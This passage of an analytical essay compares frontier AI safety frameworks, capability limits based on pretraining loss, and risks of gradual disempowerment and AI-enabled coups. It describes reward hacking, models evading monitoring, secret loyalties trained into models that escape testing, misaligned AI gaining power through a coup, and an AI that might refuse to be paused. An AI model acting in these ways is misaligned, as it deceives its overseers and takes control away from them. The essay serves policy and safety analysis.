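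It is also unclear how many of the rules now apply. The full outside review and both scenarios in which Anthropic must delay depend on a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses this threshold. But Anthropic met the threshold without attributing this to any model, and it does not think Mythos 5.2 qualifies. On a strict reading, Anthropic could wait until the next model to hold an outside review. One delay rule does cover a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but only when no competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

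### Hidden flaws and a rate of change

Nuclear weapons and pandemics are poor guides to both of these dangers, though for different reasons. The pandemic comparison partly holds for cyberattacks, because a hacking program can spread between computers much as a virus spreads between people. But the program exploits flaws that already exist in systems nobody thinks of as weapons. Nobody can estimate the worst case by counting undiscovered flaws, the way RAND's team could by counting warheads.

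The same ability also lets defenders find those flaws first. Suppose that a billion computers run a program with a serious flaw. If its makers issue a fix and 90% of the computers install it within a month, attackers can still reach the other 100 million. Attacks using the same flaw could kill no one or thousands of people, depending on whether those computers are games consoles or hospital equipment. OpenAI's definition of Critical therefore describes what the model can do and gives no number of victims. The harm would depend on which systems are vulnerable and how quickly their owners repair them, which testing the model can't measure.

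Automated research is dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare for other threats, though it kills no one directly. Suppose that at the normal pace a model able to design a dangerous new virus is three years away, and that governments need two years to set up good screening of DNA orders. They have a year to spare. If AI research doubles in speed, the model arrives in eighteen months, six months before the screening is ready.

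Faster research could also speed up the screening. If it cut the work from two years to fifteen months, governments would be ready three months early. So the argument over automated research is largely about whether protection can keep up. Some protective work can, such as finding software flaws. But passing laws, building equipment and persuading laboratories to use it will probably fall behind, because they depend much less on research.

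Both thresholds also involve an AI system that might act against its developers. OpenAI had to secure Astra's training as well as its release, and Anthropic wants AI to monitor other AI systems as they do research. Nuclear inspectors and biosafety laboratories work to contain materials that can't plan, so neither company could borrow these measures from them.

### A limit on capability itself

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of rule, which would limit models' general capabilities, whatever harm the models might do. It would not need a threat model for each catastrophe, so it could cover dangers nobody has described yet.

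The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It applies to a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage, and that later methods mainly harness it. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss:

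loss = −(average of ln p)

perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured the loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty about the next fragment.

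Under the proposal, developers would agree on a series of limits, based on loss and other measurements. No developer would pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea and wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

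Loss has one clear advantage over the amount of computing power used in training, which California and the EU use to decide which models their laws cover. More efficient methods can let a developer build a much stronger model with the same computing power, an improvement that loss would register but a computing limit would miss. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure, but preferred it to computing power because better efficiency appears to be a large part of the current acceleration.

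Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that it can't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces in Japanese, show how much that can be:

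| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model of the four. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI gave some reason to agree in August, when it warned that models can learn to collect high rewards without doing what their developers intended, and that this becomes more serious as models learn to carry out cyberattacks.

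The best example of what a loss limit would miss also comes from that August. The training that OpenAI paused and the large run that it held back were both reinforcement learning, so a limit based only on loss would have allowed them. Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside loss, so this objection applies to a limit based on loss alone, not to his broader plan. Kaplan wants developers to track models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the same index.

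Each company calculates loss on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures are falling but not the figures themselves. A single limit, such as 0.7, would mean something different at each company. Developers could share a test text, but they could then train on it, so an outside party would have to keep it secret. Kaplan also proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies. METR has shown at Anthropic that this is possible, but it worked there by invitation, and Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see.

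## Slow loss of human influence and AI-assisted seizures of power

Most thresholds in safety frameworks concern a person or an AI model doing something plainly dangerous, such as making a virus or breaking into a computer. Since 2024 researchers have described other routes to catastrophe. People might gradually lose influence over society as AI systems take over their work. Many smaller harms from AI might leave society too weak to survive a shock. Or a small group might use AI to seize power in a country. Any of these could be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, even with few deaths, if people could never regain control of their future.

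### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
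3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of steering weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since companies can use money to gain political influence and then use the influence to make more money.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps not even enough to keep themselves alive.

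Much of the argument rests on the influence that people have without trying. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI did the work, companies would have less reason to serve them. Governments similarly depend on taxpayers, and states that live on oil revenue, which depend on them less, tend to be less responsive to them. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, but AI that replaced them could remove that limit.

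One remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could leave citizens dependent on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes.

People might stay rich while losing influence, or AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands over the Earth to AI and dies out as a result. That is one person's guess, and it is far above the 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 that AI experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

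The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people won't stop the process in time. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and countries that limit their use of AI will lose out to those that don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two economies start at the same size. One hands most decisions to AI and grows by 7% a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 3%. After 25 years, the cautious economy's share of their combined output has fallen from half to 28%. That is a serious loss of power, but its voters have had 25 years to notice, and they still have considerable bargaining power.

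Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out the political movements and open conflict that a change this large would probably provoke. Jedlička doesn't find this reassuring, because people act on what they expect. Customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin a sound one by withdrawing their money, and fear of advanced AI could likewise cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

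The criticism is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, including the possibility that states will use AI to predict and prevent protests. But they show only that resistance would be difficult, not that it would fail. They also think people can still intervene.

### Accumulating damage and a final shock

Ord uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this view with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative view, AI causes many separate disruptions, none of them existential, which worsen one another through the economy, politics and the military. Society gradually becomes less able to recover from a shock, until an event that a healthier society could have survived causes a permanent collapse.

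Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Institutions have lost too much public trust to restore order, governments are too busy at home to cooperate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

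Safety frameworks do cover part of this scenario, because several have thresholds for cyberattack. They don't cover how fragile society has become. Suppose that the chance of such an attack is 10% per decade, and that it would lead to permanent collapse in one case in 1,000 in a healthy society but one in 50 in a fragile one:

chance of collapse = chance of attack × chance that the attack leads to collapse

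In a hypothetical case, the risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per decade, although no model has become better at hacking. A company's cyber tests could then give the same result every year while the risk grew twentyfold.

The claim that nobody could recover is the hardest step to defend. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 demonstrated. The pandemic did show how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered from it. RAND's team thought people would probably survive even a full nuclear war and could rebuild. The argument is therefore more convincing for catastrophes in general than for existential ones, and Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker version.

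### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, start from the fact that anyone who wants to seize a state normally needs many helpers. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do their jobs, and a few people might control all of it. The report describes three ways this could happen, even in an established democracy:

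- A political or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The heads of an AI project train a secret loyalty to themselves into their models, which the military later uses.
- Senior people in a company or government keep the most capable models to themselves, and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they are strong enough to take over.

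The least certain step is using powerful AI to take control of a country. The plotters would need AI systems that already ran enough of the armed forces, or could defeat them, while nobody else had comparable systems to resist them. An army that kept its human soldiers and bought AI from several suppliers would be much harder to take over. A secret loyalty would also have to go undetected in testing, although Anthropic's difficulty in ruling out hidden misalignment suggests that this is possible.

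A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup attempt would make it easier for misaligned AI systems to take power, because the plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the seizure and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control.

A mild form of exclusive access already exists. Through a programme called Glasswing, Anthropic decided which organisations could use its Mythos model to protect important infrastructure. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a forum post, accepts that Anthropic appears to be acting responsibly, but raises the concern that a private company is choosing who gets a strategically important ability without any agreed criteria. Restricting access to a dangerous model is also a standard safeguard against criminal misuse, but it means that fewer people can use the model, and the company that built it is among those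 who still can.

### Why a test for sudden mass death misses them

| | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulated damage | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a single incident? | No | A final shock, after years of damage | Usually, though preparation may take years |
| Does it need a malicious person? | No | No single one | Yes, probably inside a government or AI company |
| Do many people die? | Perhaps, near the end | Yes, after the shock | Not necessarily |
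| What could a test of one model show? | How well it does people's jobs | How well it hacks or manipulates | Whether it would help plotters, or shows signs of a hidden loyalty |

OpenAI requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, and California requires it to occur in a single incident. These requirements tend to exclude damage that builds up while people could still reverse it. Another difficulty is that no single party is to blame. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as the sum of many local decisions to hand something over to AI, often for good reasons. Humanity has no central authority that could assess the combined effect of those decisions and object to it.

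A developer can test whether its model can do an accountant's work, but that test can't show how much say people will have in running companies once many developers sell such models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control would have to happen after developers release their models, through how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

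Unlike a slow loss of human influence, a coup has culprits, and a developer could test for some of the warning signs. The frameworks miss coups mainly because most of their threat models concern outsiders who misuse or steal a model, but the people best placed to attempt an AI-enabled coup may run the company or its largest government customer.

### What Google and Anthropic partly cover

Google DeepMind's framework mentions structural risks only as something that AI research abilities could make worse. If structural risks grew without an advance in those abilities, for example because companies adopted existing models more widely, they would not reach any of the framework's thresholds.

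Google DeepMind's manipulation level comes closer, but it covers someone misusing a model's power to persuade, so a popular assistant that shifted millions of users' opinions without anyone intending it would fit poorly. The company counts the slowness of the harm as a reason for lighter security. Slow harm does give people time to respond, but only if somebody is measuring it.

Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient protection against insiders for its misuse categories. Anthropic, by contrast, recommends that once AI automates research, developers prevent even employees with the highest access, "up to and including the company's CEO", from using the AI to cause catastrophic harm. It also wants developers to make a strong argument that nobody has deliberately trained dangerous goals into a model, which would cover many secret loyalties.

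These recommendations are for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan relies on its searchable logs of AI development, which should also reveal training that departs from its published principles, and that would make a secret loyalty harder to install. But the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate, so someone the controls are meant to restrain also judges them. As checks on this, Anthropic shares the unredacted assessment with at least 200 employees, and its trustees can request an outside review.

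The automated research threshold, which mentions the global balance of power, is the closest Anthropic comes to covering political risks. But it concerns the speed of research, so it wouldn't apply to a government that used existing models to watch and silence its opponents.

### The case for leaving these risks out

Developers give several reasons for a narrow framework. Anthropic describes its policy as "not designed to be comprehensive" and wants to keep it focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal rules, also makes addressing the most severe risks the primary goal. A company that had to assess every way AI might change society could spend its time on paperwork and neglect its weapons filters. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives this argument some support. It finds that the greatest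 pressure now comes from crime, unreliable information and attacks on critical systems, while the effects of structural risks build up over time.

That is a good argument for a short list, but it doesn't settle which risks belong on it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, gradual disempowerment is as severe as anything the frameworks cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) proposes that a company that leaves out a risk should justify this with published research, its own threat modelling or the judgement of named outside experts, which is a fair standard. It scored one company at 10% on this point for leaving out loss of control and automated research without explanation.

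Companies also say they deal with these risks elsewhere. Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google to its wider responsibility practices. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's fullest explanation. It defines structural risks as harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. It sets these risks aside because each may need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't create alone.

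This is probably the developers' best argument. OpenAI or Google can't decide how a country taxes AI or how many judges it employs. But the definition doesn't fit most coups, since a company could prevent one by auditing its models and limiting what its own executives can do. Other teams may not cover these risks either. A usage policy mainly restrains customers, and a research team can publish an alarming result that nobody is obliged to act on. Kasirzadeh warns that when separate groups handle social and catastrophic risks, harms that neither group covers can build up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists unlawful surveillance among the prominent risks that existing frameworks emphasize less.

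The remaining objection is that a threshold can't restrain anyone if nobody can tell whether it has been crossed, and that it may reassure the public for no reason. Kasirzadeh answers a similar objection by arguing that the complexity of accumulative risk is an advantage because it is realistic. That answer seems too quick, since a realistic account can still describe a risk that is impossible to measure, and Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the critical thresholds to later work.

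Developers already accept imprecise thresholds when they think a danger is serious enough. Anthropic, for example, declared its automated research threshold met on the basis of forecasts. Measurable thresholds also don't necessarily bind a company. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company hasn't committed to a pause if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answered that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically, and that the earlier commitments were meant to work mainly by leading to regulation.

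These arguments support treating the two risks differently. Developers have a weak case for leaving coups out of their frameworks, because they control much of what a plotter would need. They have a stronger case for not unilaterally setting a threshold for gradual disempowerment, but they should still measure how people use their models.

### Proposals for measuring influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they would track how much widely read or watched material people still create. For politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. They leave open where the tipping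 points are and how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for early signs of lost human influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It searched for cases where the model might distort users' picture of reality or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. That rate could still mean tens of thousands of severe cases each day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. The results are limited evidence about institutions, because a government could hand its decisions to AI even if every citizen used chatbots sensibly.

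Some researchers have tried to define influence more formally. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human influence, to 1, for strong influence. It treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of regaining influence. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the loss is permanent, and no score shows whose influence has survived. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a person's power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proposes AI systems that try to preserve it. Its measure doesn't yet cover people's power over what others can do, which is central to politics. Such a system might also sometimes refuse to let people pause it.

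*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests tracking human control in armed forces over time, using methods like those used in forecasting, to spot a slow decline. It adds that researchers still need a formal definition of human control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) shows how control can decline without anything breaking, for instance when AI has written so much of a company's code that the safety margin shrinks through ordinary use. It also finds that published frameworks specify who may expand an AI system's role but not who may reduce it.

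*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* distinguishes between gaining an advantage from AI and using that advantage to disempower the majority. The distinction matters because a company could have a large lead and never abuse it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers write and enforce rules against helping with coups, audit models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Sharing the best systems conflicts with the weapons safeguards, since every additional party with unrestricted access is another possible source of misuse or theft, so the parties would have to be few and closely supervised.

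Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Nobody has built anything like this for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that even OpenAI's narrower federal proposal contained far more about overriding state laws than about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would carry out the assessments.

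### What a usable threshold would need

A threshold for "human influence" in general would be too vague to use. It would work better if it applied to a particular institution and question, such as whether a benefits agency could still decide claims without AI. That question also helps distinguish AI that assists people from AI that displaces them, because an agency that can switch off its AI with tolerable disruption still has a choice.

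The threshold has to leave time to act. Suppose that an agency has 1,000 caseworkers and needs at least 600 to run without AI. It loses 15% of them each year, and training replacements takes two years. If it waits until 600 are left, it will have only about 430 by the time the new staff are ready. It needs to act earlier:

alarm level = minimum staff ÷ (1 − yearly loss)^(years to recover)

Here that is 600 ÷ 0.85², or about 830 caseworkers, which the agency would reach in little more than a year. At that point the AI might look like a complete success, so the law would have to specify in advance who must respond and how. The agency or the legislature, but not the AI developer, could restore the staff. Someone who didn't profit from the AI would also need to check the numbers, perhaps by having the agency work without it for a week each year.

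For coups, the developer could use an existing threshold, the point at which a model can automate research. A few people may then be able to do work that used to require hundreds of colleagues, any of whom might have objected. A company could promise that from then on no single person, including the chief executive, could alone change a model's training or use it without safeguards, and it could let outside inspectors check the logs. Anthropic has already met that threshold, but its policy still includes controls on the chief executive only as a recommendation to the industry.
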